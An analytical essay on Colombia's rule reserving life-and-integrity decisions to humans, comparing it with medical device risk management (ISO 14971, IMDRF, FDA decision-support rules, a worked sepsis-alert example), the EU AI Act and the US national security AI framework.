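# Risk-Based Design of Algorithms That Affect Human Life, and the Rule That Only Humans Decide in Health and National Security

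## What the rule says and where it comes from

Colombia's *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial* (Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence) is a guide to designing and using AI systems. The national government published it in March 2021, according to Universidad Externado (2025). Its safety principle includes a short rule for algorithms whose results can affect a person's life or integrity (freedom from harm to body or mind). The rule covers, for example, algorithms that some hospitals use to rank patients by urgency and those that some armed forces use to pick out possible targets.

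The rule's wording comes from *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Guío Español, 2020), a discussion draft of August 2020. Under the draft, whoever designs or deploys an algorithm should follow a system of risks, establishing what harm particular results could do and whether anyone can prevent it. An algorithm should never lead to a result that endangers a human being's integrity. Only humans may make such decisions, and algorithms serve as guides when people decide about the life and integrity of others. The draft gives health and national security as examples.

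The clause does not define a "system of risks", but safety engineers have settled terms for describing one, which a supermarket can illustrate. A puddle in an aisle is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The risk combines the likelihood that a shopper will slip with the severity of the fall, so the same puddle poses a greater risk where many customers are elderly. The residual risk is the chance of a fall that remains after someone has mopped the floor and put out a warning sign. A risk catalogue lists hazards such as puddles, high shelves and loose cables, each with its severity, likelihood and safeguards. For an algorithm, the hazards to list are wrong, late or missing outputs.

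Guío Español worked out each principle in three layers, taken from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo: the ethics of data, of algorithms and of practices. The data layer concerns how people collect, store and use information, the algorithm layer concerns the model and its results, and the practices layer concerns the conduct of those who build and run it. For safety, the data layer covers confidentiality and protection against tampering, including inputs altered to fool a model. The practices layer calls for codes of conduct against activities that endanger people. The rule about human decisions is in the algorithm layer, so it limits what a model may do but does not cover how the doctor or officer who receives the output should work. Training, staffing and time to think belong in the practices layer, which does not address them under the safety principle.

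### A permanent rule beside a temporary one

The draft's principle of human control, which comes just before the safety principle, changes over time. At first, people keep total control over a system's decisions. Nothing happens until a person approves, as when a banking app holds a payment until the account holder confirms it. Engineers call this a human in the loop. Once the technology has matured in Colombia, systems may have more autonomy, so long as people can intervene when results go wrong. With this arrangement, called a human on the loop (Guío Español wrote "over the loop"), the system acts and a person can stop it, as a driver can brake to turn off cruise control. The transition should also take account of social effects, above all job losses.

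Under both principles, algorithms begin as decision support, which is software whose output a person considers before deciding, like a navigation app that proposes a route. The principles differ on autonomous decisions, which take effect without anyone's approval, as when a spam filter removes a message before its recipient has seen it. Under the human control principle, algorithms are guides "en un principio" (to begin with), whereas the safety clause limits them to that role in any case, with no end date.

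Suppose that some future government declares the technology mature. The human control principle would then allow a hospital to let software adjust a patient's insulin while a nurse watches and can switch it off, but the safety clause would not. Lawyers usually resolve such conflicts by letting the specific rule override the general one, which would make life and integrity a standing exception to the transition. That is probably the better interpretation, since the safety clause would otherwise add little. But neither principle ranks the two, provides a measure of maturity, or names a body to declare it. Guío Español was also writing about the specialised machine-learning systems of 2020 and set general AI aside as closer to fiction, so the draft is a poor guide to what "mature" would mean for anything broader.

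The clause also has an internal difficulty. People draw up risk catalogues because they cannot rule out harm, so some risk remains and somebody has to accept it or withdraw the system. Yet the clause then forbids any result that endangers a person. Read literally, this ban would exclude nearly every medical algorithm. A program that ranks emergency patients only guides the doctor, but it will sometimes place a very sick patient too low, and that patient is endangered when the doctor follows the ranking and sees them late.

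The last of the three sentences may resolve this problem. "Such decisions" refers back to results that endanger someone, so read literally, the clause leaves dangerous decisions to humans instead of banning them altogether. This makes sense in surgery, where every operation puts the patient at risk and someone must judge whether the risk is worth taking. The ban would then cover algorithms that act alone, and the system of risks would govern the advice that algorithms give. Guío Español used the same construction for discrimination, writing that no system may produce results that damage a group's well-being and that only humans may take "such decisions", within the limits of human rights law.

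On either interpretation, the draft's own evidence gives little support to a categorical rule. Its chapter on harms draws on a study of AI in six sectors from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. For medical diagnosis, the only harm it lists is interference with private and family life, not physical injury. On policing, it recounts how Uruguay's interior ministry bought the crime-prediction program PredPol and in less than three years replaced it with statistical tools the ministry had built itself. Guío Español concluded that this evidence did not support generalisations about health or criminal justice, and that each use had to be assessed in context. The rule on life and integrity therefore began as a judgement of principle, and evidence on whether it protects people has to come from elsewhere.

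### From draft to non-binding guide

The draft followed from a national policy on digital transformation and AI that Colombia's government adopted in November 2019. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, commissioned the draft for a presidential advisory office, and it carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the official opinion of the government or the bank. The final text had four authors, whom Bogotá's health authority, Secretaría Distrital de Salud (2023), lists as Guío Español, Elena Tamayo Uribe, Pablo Gómez Ayerbe and María Paula Mujica.

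The framework's scope narrowed between the draft and the final version. Guío Español had wanted one framework for both the public and private sectors. The final version, as quoted in Ulrich Astaiza's *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* (2023), is a "guía no obligatoria", a non-binding guide, for the national public sector. It is therefore not addressed to private clinics, and public hospitals may disregard it without penalty. The list of principles also seems to have shrunk, from ten in the draft to the nine that Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio count in *The Colombian case*.

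All three writers worked on the framework or its draft, and they defend its voluntary character. They argue that a guide requires less procedure than a statute, adapts more easily to technical change, and does not deter organisations from using AI by threatening sanctions. They add that private firms may follow if public bodies adopt it first. They also point to eight practical tools that accompany the principles, including a national registry, modelled on those in Amsterdam and Helsinki, where public bodies report their algorithms and the steps they have taken to meet the principles. But Muñoz and colleagues also cite a study that weakens their case. It was done for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and found no evidence that a code of ethics changes software developers' decisions.

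Ulrich Astaiza, a lawyer, considers the framework advanced in content but too weak to enforce, and calls on Congress to legislate. Ulrich Astaiza argues that the constitution already applies in the meantime, so an algorithm that works exactly as its maker intended is still defective if its results violate fundamental rights. *Ethical Frameworks and Regulatory Governance* (Thoene, García Alonso and Dávila Benavides, 2024) places Colombia's whole AI strategy among market-oriented models that rely on self-regulation. The study is based on policy documents and a single interview, with the draft's author, so it is better evidence of the thinking behind the strategy than of its effects.

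Congress has since come close to binding rules and let them lapse. The Ministry of Science filed a bill in 2025 (number 043 in the Senate) that merged more than thirteen earlier initiatives, and President Gustavo Petro asked Congress to treat it as urgent. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular* compares its scheme to a traffic light:

- Red, for prohibited uses with few exceptions, took in covert manipulation, social scoring of citizens, and real-time facial recognition in public places. Only a judge could have authorised that last use, and only in urgent cases such as a search for a missing person.
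- Yellow, for high-risk uses under strict supervision, took in hiring, state subsidies, predictions of reoffending, and investigations by police and prosecutors.
- Green, for everything else, carried little more than a duty to tell people that they were dealing with AI.

That would have given the phrase "system of risks" a legal meaning. Lozano (2026) reports in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* that the technology industry's association asked Congress to drop the bill, arguing that 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4 per cent of those use AI. Congress never voted on the bill. A 1992 law requires Congress to shelve any bill that does not pass within two sessions, and the deadline for this one expired on 19 June 2026. It was the second general AI bill to be shelved this way in about a year.

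New bills followed within weeks. Senator John Amaya filed one in July, among the first three bills of the senator's term (Rodriguez Pinarete, 2026, *John Amaya arranca su gestión en el Congreso con tres proyectos*). Writing in Revista Raya a month after the shelving, Lozano counted at least three general proposals, but mentioned two in early October. One lawyer interviewed for Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) describes bill 025 of 2026 as largely a copy of the shelved text, with changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition. Another expects Abelardo de la Espriella's new government not to back it as it stands.

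Public bodies therefore still work from policy and guidance. CONPES (2025), the government's council for economic and social policy, approved a national AI policy in February 2025 with ethics and governance as its first axis. Presidencia de la República's *Uso responsable de la IA* is an ethical guide for public entities that develop, introduce or use AI systems. OlarteMoure's *Use of artificial intelligence in the Colombian public sector*, a law firm summary, links the guide to Colombia's 2012 data protection law and lists opaque automated decisions among the dangers the guide addresses. MinTIC, the ministry for information technology, puts human centrality and the public good first among the principles in its separate guidance on safe AI. An agency that wants to follow the 2021 rule can draw on this advice, but no statute defines which uses count as high risk.

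### What it takes for a human to decide

Two international texts from 2021 contain similar rules. UNESCO's member states, including Colombia, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that November. It states that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that a human should make the final decision where it may be irreversible. The words "as a rule" allow for exceptions, while the Colombian "only" does not. The *Recommendation* also allows people to choose to rely on AI in limited contexts, provided that they remain responsible.

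The World Health Organization had published *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* in June. The document bases the requirement that humans remain in control of medical decisions on respect for human autonomy. Unlike the Colombian clause, it also includes a duty to ensure that care providers have the information they need to use AI safely and effectively.

That duty bears on an ambiguity in every version of the rule, which could require either formal approval or independent judgement. Formal approval means that a person signs off on an output, whether or not that person has judged the case. Independent judgement requires enough time, information and authority to reach a different result. For example, one sports club's treasurer might sign a stack of completed cheques without checking them, while another's compares each invoice with the order and refuses to sign when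 the amounts differ. Both clubs can truthfully report that the treasurer approves every payment.

A human in the loop guarantees only formal approval. A doctor who confirms two hundred computer rankings in an hour is in the loop for each of them, but has little time to judge any. Even with enough time, people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. The difference between approving and deciding also matters for blame, because under the draft's responsibility principle, whoever makes a decision based on an output is responsible for its effects.

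The Colombian draft can be read either way. A signature alone would meet the requirement that humans "take" the decision, but the word "guide" implies someone who is weighing a choice. Other principles in the draft would give that person some of the information needed for independent judgement. Transparency includes publishing an algorithm's accuracy and its rates of false alarms and missed cases, and explanation means putting such information in terms that users can understand. The principles of human control and safety do not cover whether that person has enough time or the authority to refuse.

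The two readings also require different evidence. An auditor can confirm formal approval from a log of names and timestamps. To confirm independent judgement, the auditor would have to find out how long people spent on each case, what else they looked at, how often they overruled the system, and whether they were right to do so.

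## How risk catalogues are built for health care

Medical device manufacturers have long had to draw up risk catalogues, and the method they use could help define Colombia's phrase "system of risks". The main standard is ISO 14971, which the International Organization for Standardization last revised in 2019 and which applies to everything from syringes to programs that read scans. A manufacturer that follows it states what the device is for, lists the hazards, traces each one to a harm, estimates how severe and likely that harm is, chooses safeguards, judges the risk that remains, and keeps collecting information once the device is in use. The standard does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers must set their own criteria in advance in a written plan.

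This method is hard to apply to software, which seldom injures anyone directly. A faulty infusion pump can overdose a patient, but a faulty diagnostic program gives a doctor wrong information, which may lead to an injury later. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, has tried to adapt the method. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), usually called N81, explains how to describe a program and find its risks. N81 is not binding, and it warns against using it as a checklist.

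A hypothetical sepsis alert can show how the steps work. The alert checks hospital patients' records and notifies a nurse or doctor when it finds signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Patients do better when treatment starts early.

### From intended use to a list of hazards

The manufacturer starts with a statement of intended use. A template from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) covers the medical purpose, condition, patients, users, setting, contraindications, inputs, outputs, and how the outputs fit into clinical work. For example, a sepsis alert might be intended to help ward nurses and doctors detect early signs of sepsis in adult inpatients, with each alarm prompting a bedside assessment.

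The rest of the catalogue depends on that statement, because two identical programs with different contexts of use count as different devices. IMDRF compares two versions of a program that shows trends in heart failure patients' data. In one version only the patients see the trends, and in the other their clinicians see them too. Clinicians can interpret the data better, which lowers some risks, but the program then has to make sense to two very different kinds of user. IMDRF concludes that adding a trained user does not always reduce the hazards, which is a reason not to treat a professional's involvement as a safeguard in itself.

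Next comes a description of the software: where its data come from, what kind of output it gives, how far users can follow its logic, how it changes after release, and how independently it acts. N81 distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

- **Non-autonomous:** decision support, such as a program that suggests a diagnosis.
- **Supervised:** the output takes effect without approval, with a human on the loop.
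- **Conditionally autonomous:** the output takes effect without a user in some cases only. A program might file normal scans by itself and send abnormal ones to a clinician.
- **Autonomous:** the output takes effect without any user intervention.

Colombia's safety clause would allow only non-autonomous software where life or integrity is at stake, but it can be hard to tell which software is non-autonomous. N81 gives the example of a program that searches health records for prediabetes and shows a doctor every patient above a certain score. IMDRF classes this program as conditionally autonomous because the doctor never hears about the patients below the threshold and may make no decision about them. The program can be mistaken for decision support because a doctor reviews each flagged patient.

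The sepsis alert has the same feature in a milder form, because a person responds to every alarm but nobody approves the program's result when it raises none. Ward staff still see the patient, so they may notice what the software missed, while the doctor in the prediabetes example may not get that chance for years. A rule that only humans may decide must specify whether a program makes a decision when it raises no alarm, and the Colombian clause doesn't specify this.

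To find hazards, the analyst takes each feature in the description and asks why it matters. IMDRF's N81 lists questions for this, such as whether the program could become a single point of failure, whether it could send so many notifications that staff stop responding, and whether users have enough time to review the basis for an output. Its questions on autonomy cover only whether a user is in the loop and whether that user is a health professional. The answers would establish only formal approval. The question about review time, which bears on independent judgement, appears under the timing of the output, and no question covers the user's authority to overrule the program.

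The analyst then follows each hazard to a harm. Some harms are direct, as when software controls the delivery of a drug. Most are indirect, and IMDRF recommends counting a loss of effectiveness as a harm too, so that a biased program belongs in the catalogue before anyone can point to an injured patient. A short catalogue for the sepsis alert might look like this, with severity on the five-step scale that N81 gives as an example (catastrophic, critical, serious, minor, negligible):

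| Hazard | Path to harm | Severity | What the likelihood depends on | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm for a septic patient | Treatment starts late and organs fail | Catastrophic | Whether staff notice the illness unaided | Routine checks of every patient, whatever the software shows |
| Alarm for a patient without sepsis | Patient receives needless antibiotics, and staff lose time for others | Minor to serious | The number of false alarms and the care staff take in checking them | A confirming test before treatment, where the delay is safe |
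| Late alarm | Staff act after the patient has deteriorated | Critical | How often new data reach the software | A display of the time of the latest data |
| Outage that staff mistake for good news | Several patients go unmonitored at once | Catastrophic | Whether anyone notices the outage | A visible warning and a manual fallback |

### Estimating likelihood when nobody can predict software failure

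For software, likelihood is harder to estimate than severity. Analysts often split likelihood into two parts:

*probability of harm = probability of a hazardous situation × probability that the situation leads to harm*

Engineers can estimate how likely a mechanical part is to fail by running a thousand valves until they wear out. Software does not wear out, and every copy has the same faults. A fault can go unnoticed for years until particular inputs trigger it, and it then recurs whenever those inputs do. IMDRF notes that there is no broad agreement on how to calculate the probability of software failure, and that usability also affects the chance of harm. It therefore suggests setting the probability of failure to 1 and estimating the rest of the chance of harm from other factors where possible.

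The analyst assumes that the sepsis alert has missed a patient, then asks how fast untreated sepsis progresses, how often a nurse visits, and whether the nurse would suspect sepsis without an alarm. Because the probability of a miss is set to 1, the likelihood of harm depends largely on whether people catch the error, and the analysis therefore focuses on the human check.

Assuming failure is useful even when a developer can measure how often a statistical model errs, because a measured error rate holds only for patients like those in the test. The rate can change with the population, the equipment or local record-keeping. Under this assumption, a manufacturer cannot dismiss a severe harm because the software did well in one study. But if every program is assumed certain to fail, the analysis cannot show that an accurate one is safer than a poor one, so buyers and regulators still need the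 error rates.

### Sorting software into categories

Regulators cannot examine every product with equal care, so they also sort software by its potential impact. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) offers a table for the purpose, which N81 supplements without replacing. One side of the table gives the state of the patient's condition:

- In a **critical** condition, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline.
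- In a **serious** condition, accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or timely treatment matters for limiting irreversible effects, but the user normally has time to spot a bad recommendation.
- In a **non-serious** condition, the illness changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

The other side gives the significance of the information. Software may treat or diagnose, which leads to immediate or near-term action. It may drive clinical management by guiding the next test or treatment, or inform clinical management without triggering early action.

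| What the software's information does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact and category I the lowest. A program that reads brain scans to choose treatment for an acute stroke is in category IV, and one that stores past blood pressure readings for a doctor's later review is in category I. If software has several uses that fall into different categories, the highest one applies. IMDRF also treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without specialist support.

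The sepsis alert concerns a critical condition, so it falls into category IV if it diagnoses sepsis and category III if it drives clinical management by identifying early signs and prompting an examination. IMDRF likewise places a program that determines whether a skin lesion is malignant in category IV, and one that supplements a clinician's other information in category III. A manufacturer can therefore obtain a lower category by describing its product as an aid. Even an honest description may prove wrong in a busy clinic where nobody has time to consult anything else.

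A rival formula deals with that problem more directly. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set it out in V&V 40, a 2018 standard for computer models that help to evaluate medical devices. The formula combines the model's influence on a decision, relative to the other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same two factors in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about drugs. One of its examples is a trial of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, where a model predicts which participants can safely go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. If the model alone determines who leaves, its influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant could suffer the reaction with no help nearby.

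The two schemes overlap, since "significance of the information" resembles influence and the patient's condition is a rough guide to consequence. But the 2014 table relies on the manufacturer's description of the product, whereas applying the formula means examining what else informs the decision. On a well-staffed ward, the sepsis alert may be one sign among many. At night, with one nurse for a whole corridor, the same software may have more influence because its alert may be the only thing that brings a doctor to the bedside. The formula therefore suits the Colombian rule better, because it distinguishes a guide that people weigh from one they simply follow. Its drawback is that manufacturers must estimate influence before anyone has used the product, and they are likely to base the estimate on the workflow they hope for.

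Whichever scheme applies, IMDRF advises categorising software early in design by its initial rather than residual risk, before counting any safeguards. This is because the category helps determine how closely a regulator examines a product, including its safeguards. If a manufacturer could count the benefit of a doctor's review first, its product might fall into a low category and avoid the examination that would have tested whether the review works.

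### Where human review ranks among safeguards

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures to the device or its manufacturing process, and only then rely on safety information and, where appropriate, training. For example, a supermarket manager with a leaking freezer would first repair it, then lay non-slip matting, and put up a warning sign last. The manager may do all three, but should not use the sign as a reason to leave the leak.

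Human review can fall at two places in this order. If the software withholds a prescription until a clinician confirms it, the review is a protective measure because the device enforces it. A line in the manual telling clinicians to use their own judgement is safety information, which belongs to the last group. A manufacturer can build formal approval into a product, but software cannot make a clinician think about the decision, so independent judgement depends mostly on instructions, training and the hospital's staffing. The Colombian clause makes human judgement the main protection for life and integrity, while device engineers would first look for a safer design.

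For the sepsis alert, a safer design might use more reliable data or a threshold that misses fewer patients. A protective measure might automatically send a second notice to a senior nurse when nobody responds. ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to check whether a safeguard creates new risks. The second notice could add to the noise on the ward, and staff could learn to ignore both messages.

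The manufacturer then compares the residual risk with the criteria in its plan. If the risk is too high and further safeguards are impractical, the manufacturer can go ahead only if the medical benefits outweigh the risk. This step resolves the conflict in the Colombian clause between managing danger and forbidding it, because under ISO 14971 some danger always remains and a named organisation has to justify it in writing.

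Monitoring continues after release because use in hospitals can reveal hazards that testing missed. In N81's prediabetes example, the developers verify performance every year and clinicians validate it at each site, since accuracy may vary with the local population. A change to the software or its intended use means reviewing the catalogue and possibly the category.

### The sepsis alert in numbers

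Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have sepsis. The sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of the septic patients. Its specificity is 90 per cent, meaning that it correctly leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged. It catches 400 septic patients and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 patients without sepsis.

Staff receive 1,350 alarms, of which only 400, or about 30 per cent, are correct. Someone has to examine the patient each time, because treating every alarm as a diagnosis would mean treating 950 people for sepsis they do not have. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since only 100 of the 8,650 patients without one have sepsis, or about one in 87. A nurse could work for weeks without seeing a missed case, and might reasonably come to assume that a patient with no alarm does not have sepsis.

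Suppose that staff who judge every patient independently find 60 of the 100 cases the alert missed, while staff who trust the alert find only 30. The first group then finds 460 septic patients and overlooks 40, while the second finds 430 and overlooks 70. Trusting the alert has increased the number of overlooked patients by 75 per cent, although the software performed identically. These figures are invented, and experiments on automation bias give a better idea of the effect's real size. An auditor who checked only whether a human responded to each alarm could find both groups fully compliant.

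The benefit also depends on how many cases staff would have found without the software. If they would have found 440, the independent group finds 20 more patients with the alert, and the trusting group finds 10 fewer. Sensitivity and specificity alone are not enough to predict which outcome a hospital will get, so results from sepsis alerts in real hospitals matter.

The manufacturer can change the threshold to reduce either missed cases or false alarms, but reducing one increases the other. If sensitivity rises to 90 per cent and specificity falls to 80, the alert misses only 50 septic patients but raises 1,900 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in five is correct. Moving the software to healthier wards also changes the risks, even if the code stays the same. With the original settings and only 100 septic patients among the 10,000, the alert would produce 80 correct alarms and 990 false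 ones, so about 7 per cent would be correct.

### How US law separates guiding from deciding

The United States has written a version of the distinction between guiding and deciding into statute. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

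1. **Inputs:** it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations:** it supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
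4. **Review:** it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

The review criterion comes close to a legal definition of independent judgement. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the FDA, recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, method, underlying data and validation results in plain language. It also recommends that the software tell the user about missing or unexpected patient data. One of its examples is a program that ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies. Doctors have plenty of time to use the program, but it fails the review criterion because they cannot see the full study reports or tell which studies best match their patient.

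US law exempts software that leaves the professional in a position to judge. Software that fails a criterion for this exemption is still legal, but it is regulated as a medical device, and the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. The Colombian clause, by contrast, reserves certain decisions for people however good the evidence for a program may be.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. The agency relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. It still holds that a specific output or directive fails the recommendations criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may now suggest a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and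 earlier prescriptions. If it also analyses laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will regulate it.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made the change without seeking public comment and can withdraw its leniency at any time. The two lawyers consider some of the earlier oversight too conservative, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated the software. National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This matters because a doctor shown a single option, rather than a list to compare, may just accept or reject it without looking for a second one they would otherwise have thought of.

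The FDA has changed how it limits software for urgent decisions, but the limit remains. Under the 2022 guidance, software that supported time-critical decisions failed the recommendations criterion. The agency dropped most of that language on 6 January 2026 and deleted a leftover reference in a corrected version on 29 January. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms that urgency still counts under the review criterion. The FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias grows when people must act quickly. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a regulated device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the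 agency's overall approach to such software has not changed.

Neither version defines "time-critical". The FDA will not regulate some programs that predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it will regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and it gives no rule for the periods in between. Regulators have also judged nearly identical programs differently. IMDRF's 2014 examples include a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose, which IMDRF places in category II because it considers the condition not normally time-critical. The FDA describes almost the same program in 2026 and concludes that it supports time-critical decisions.

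Another weakness is that the review criterion concerns what the developer intends and discloses. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can work with the information, but a hospital could lawfully use exempt software even if its doctors approved every recommendation without reading it.

### The EU's risk tiers and postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, comes closer to the Colombian idea of a general system of risks. It bans some practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency about certain others, such as chatbots, and places few duties on the rest. It does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. Medical AI usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess before sale. The Act also separately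 lists certain uses as high-risk, including sorting emergency patients by urgency, which is one of the uses the Colombian clause is meant to cover.

*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that a regulated product can become high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, as well as because of its stated purpose. That would make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the strict duties by understating its product's purpose, as it can under the 2014 table.

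For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover working conditions that Colombia's safety principle leaves out, although neither article sets a minimum time per case. The Act also allows a system to act under supervision, so unlike the Colombian clause, it does not reserve medical decisions for humans.

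Hospitals will have to wait for these protections because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and the date for the separate list of high-risk uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that legislators took machinery, but not medical devices, out of the full high-risk regime. Machinery will instead get AI requirements through its own product law.

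One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, a system is presumed to meet the requirements if its manufacturer follows the EU's harmonised standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the first of these standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared that month and the rest are still in development. Until August 2028, a hospital in the EU that buys a sepsis alert can rely on existing device law, but not on the AI Act's duty of human oversight.

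## How risk catalogues are built for national security

The AI Act's duty of human oversight should apply to a hospital's sepsis alert in 2028, but it will not apply to an army's targeting software. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Since the exclusion covers only exclusive use, the Act does apply when police borrow a military face-recognition program to look for burglars. If a program stays with the army, the state itself has to write any catalogue of its risks.

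The United States produced the fullest public example of a national security risk catalogue, which sorts uses of algorithms into categories rather than scoring their harms. A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 estimates how severe and how likely each harm from a product is. An official using the US catalogue instead looks up an activity, such as tracking people by their faces, to see whether it is forbidden, requires extra safeguards or falls under ordinary rules.

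Risks are harder to score in national security than in health. A hospital can eventually count the septic patients its software missed, but an intelligence agency may never learn how many threats it overlooked, and its adversaries change their behaviour once they guess what the software looks for. There is also no agreed way to weigh the wrongful surveillance of a thousand people against one failed operation. A list of uses avoids these calculations, but it includes only the uses its writers foresaw.

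### Nine prohibited purposes

In October 2024 the Biden administration published the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* as a companion to a presidential memorandum, NSM-25. President Trump withdrew the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026, but the framework is still the best illustration of the method. It covered AI in government systems that handle intelligence, military command and similar work, and it prohibited agencies from using AI for nine purposes.

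Five of the nine prohibitions concerned individual rights. Agencies could not use AI to profile people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion. They also could not use it to infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data (bodily measurements such as fingerprints) alone. The two prohibitions that cover only unlawful conduct add little, because that conduct was already illegal.

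The other four concerned AI's role in serious decisions, which is also the subject of Colombia's safety clause. The nuclear entry barred agencies from using AI to "Remove a human 'in the loop'" when the President decides whether to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It applied to "actions critical to informing and executing" those decisions, so it covered checking a missile warning as well as the launch order. But formal approval would have satisfied the entry, which set no minimum time for anyone to question the warning.

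The targeting entry, which concerned harm to civilians, barred agencies from using AI to "Determine collateral damage and casualty estimations" before a strike unless they met two conditions. The system needed "rigorous testing and assurance" for its defined uses throughout its life, and trained people responsible for the estimates had to oversee it, "exercising appropriate levels of judgment and care". Although listed as a prohibition, the entry allowed this use when both conditions were met. It came closer than the nuclear entry to requiring independent judgement, because it mentioned training, responsibility and care, but each agency could decide what was "appropriate".

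Of the remaining two entries, one prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI unless they carried a warning to the reader. The other prohibited AI from making the final determination of a person's immigration status, including asylum. The immigration entry is the closest to the Colombian rule because it reserved a decision for humans no matter how accurate the software was. The framework therefore restricted AI more strictly in deciding immigration status than in estimating how many civilians a bomb would kill, possibly because an estimate is not yet a decision to strike, although an officer with little other information may treat it as one.

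All nine prohibitions applied only to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the prohibited things, whereas a device manufacturer's hazard list starts from accidents. A program that singled out protesters by mistake would not have breached the prohibition on profiling, so the agency would have had to catch the problem by other means.

### High-impact uses

The framework allowed a wider group of uses, called high-impact, if agencies took extra care. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to things such as national security, human rights, privacy or safety. Like the V&V 40 formula for medical models, this test combines the AI's influence on a decision with the decision's consequences, but it has no scale for either.

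Agencies also had to presume that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced any of seven activities. These were:

- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist or other security threat, where that could affect their safety, liberty or rights;
- determining immigration status;
- handling chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons;
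- running malicious software that can rewrite itself or spread without human oversight;
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone;
- certain uses from the civilian government's own list, mainly when they affected people in the United States.

Several activities appeared on both lists, and the role of the AI, or the safeguards around it, determined which rules applied.

| Activity | Prohibited | High-impact |
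|---|---|---|
| Immigration and asylum | AI makes the final determination | AI significantly influences the determination |
| Intelligence analysis | The report rests on AI alone and readers get no adequate warning | AI alone produces the analysis, and readers know it |
| Biometric data | AI infers a person's religion, ethnicity or similar traits from them | AI identifies or tracks a person in real time from them |

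Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against the definition. Department heads could add categories to the lists and had to publish any unclassified additions, but the framework gave them no power to remove categories. Each agency compiled a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses and their risks, and sent it to the President's national security adviser.

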